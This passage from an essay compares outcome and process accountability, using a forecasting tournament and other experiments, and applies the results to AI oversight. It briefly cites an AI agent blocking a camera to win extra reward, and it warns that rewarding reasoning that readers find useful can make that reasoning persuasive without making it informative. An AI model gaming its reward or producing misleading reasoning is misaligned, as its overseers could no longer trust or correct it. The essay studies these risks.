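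Members of the same research group later compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants and 137 questions about world events. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training in good forecasting methods. The researchers scored one group only on accuracy. They scored a second group on process, with half the score based on habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. A third group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

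The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.28, the combined group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The gap was smaller between individuals. It was absent on early questions and grew over the season, which would fit with people held accountable for results being freer to learn from them.

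Rewarding people for using the recommended methods produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy, even though people in every group who reported using those methods more were more accurate. This may be because people could easily increase some of the rewarded habits, such as clicking on news links, without thinking any better.

The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their forecasts about 10.6% of the times they read one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's explanations. But these changes improved accuracy no more than those prompted by the outcome group's explanations. This suggests a risk in overseeing AI by reading its reasoning, because rewarding explanations that readers find useful can make them more convincing without making them more informative.

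Results from other experiments are less consistent. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while process accountability did better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks. These averages call for caution because results varied greatly even within each group, and the paper lists identical numbers of participants for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error.

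Other research gives some support to the difference between simple and complex tasks. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue contributed separately, but not when the clues had to be interpreted together.

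In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga tried to replicate the result for simple tasks and found a much weaker effect in the same direction. Across Sluga's experiments, the differences were small and as likely to favour one kind of accountability as the other. Results were mixed on puzzles that require a sudden insight, where outcome accountability should have a clear advantage if the ceiling argument is right.

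*Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation* (2017), an experiment in which 147 people designed a product, found instead that those accountable for outcomes produced fewer ideas. People under pressure to succeed may explore less, even when nobody judges their methods. Together, the experiments show that process accountability risks conformity, but not that conformity is inevitable.

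### Accepting the limit on purpose

A supervisor who must understand all the work can approve only what they can follow. Organisations already accept this limit when supervising people. A hospital may require even a brilliant surgeon to explain an unusual operation before performing it. This prevents some good operations, but without the rule the hospital would find out which ideas were bad only after the surgeon had tried them.

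Some supporters of process supervision similarly defend the ceiling, which critics consider a drawback. MONA's designers accept losing good plans whose benefits an overseer misses, and Anthropic considers it an advantage that process supervision would not reward successes achieved in ways people can't understand.

Whether it is worth losing good methods that judges don't understand depends largely on the outcome test. In Go, a surprising move that wins is a good move, because winning is the goal. In MONA's grid experiment, blocking the camera is also a surprising move, and it earns more reward than the intended behaviour. A judge who rejects every move they don't understand would prevent the camera-blocking but also rule out the winning Go move. The forecasting tournament was more like Go. Participants could hardly make world events match their predictions, so rewarding accuracy was fairly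 safe.

The ceiling argument is strongest for tasks like these, where the outcome test captures what people want and is hard to cheat. Developers also have the least need for a judge of steps to prevent cheating in these tasks. An AI that runs a company's finances or advises a government could find unfamiliar methods far more valuable than Move 37, but a good measured result would be much weaker evidence that people should want those methods.
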